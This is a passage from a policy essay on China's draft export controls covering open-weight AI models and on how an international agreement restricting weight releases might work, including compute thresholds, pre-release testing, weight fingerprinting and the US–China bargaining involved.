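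Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, sees a more strategic motive. He told Ding and Anderson that as the hacking abilities of Chinese models approach those of American ones, Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as assets to keep under control, though it still wants Chinese companies to sell abroad.

ChinaTalk emphasises intellectual property. It notes that China has used the catalogue in recent years to protect industries it dominates, such as rare earths and batteries, and that the registration rule covers a change of ownership. Beijing recently forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk adds that Xi Jinping has treated protecting intellectual property as part of national security, so the government may not regard these motives as separate.

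The draft's exceptions suggest that Beijing wants to keep the commercial benefits of open weights while gaining the power to intervene. The draft is strictest about attack tools, sensitive data and changes of ownership, and it includes a promise to help companies publish. If preventing misuse were the first priority, the draft would be strictest about public releases, which nobody can reverse. Beijing could use the same system to refuse a release if it later concluded that open models threatened China itself.

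### What an international agreement would need

An agreement could reach foreign developers through their own governments. Its members would first have to decide which models it covered. They could start from the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which China's draft shares with California's SB 53 and President Biden's 2023 order; the ministry said it had consulted international practice. Because computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, it would be more sensible to use such thresholds only to decide which models need testing, and to use the test results to decide whether a developer may publish. Governments would then have to agree on the tests and the pass mark, and keep the questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

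Violations of an agreement on publishing weights would be easier to detect than violations of most arms control treaties, because releases are public. By contrast, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. However, a public release can't be undone, so inspectors would have to test each model beforehand.

Foreign officials could test the model on the developer's own machines, without taking a copy. To check that the developer later publishes the same version, they could record a digital fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. They would also need to fine-tune the model, since testing its refusals would show little about what it could do once users had removed them. A company that fears espionage might object to giving them that much access.

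The members would need a common interest strong enough to justify the trouble. Pandemics cross borders, which is why Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biology. The commerce ministry's answers, published in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), give this some support. The ministry justifies its ban on exporting techniques for altering pathogens partly by the need to protect the health of all humanity, and says it wants to work with other countries against the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. Such statements are easy to make, but negotiators could build on them. Agreement on hacking would be harder, because each government wants the ability for itself even if neither wants criminals to have it.

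A rule about open weights would also burden Chinese companies much more than American ones, because the strongest American models are already closed. An agreement limited to dangerous virology would reduce this imbalance, because developers could leave that subject out of their models and still publish the weights. China might still want something in return, most obviously the computing power that Washington has just restricted. After the November rule, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of breaking understandings between the two countries and promised countermeasures. Amodei supports both chip controls and cooperation on biological weapons. The controls could give China a reason to bargain, but they could also convince it that any American safety proposal is meant to hold it back.

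An agreement might need only a few members at first, because few countries have companies that can train a frontier model. As training becomes cheaper, more countries will be able to produce a model that gives the same dangerous advice, and any one of them that refused to join could release its model to everyone.
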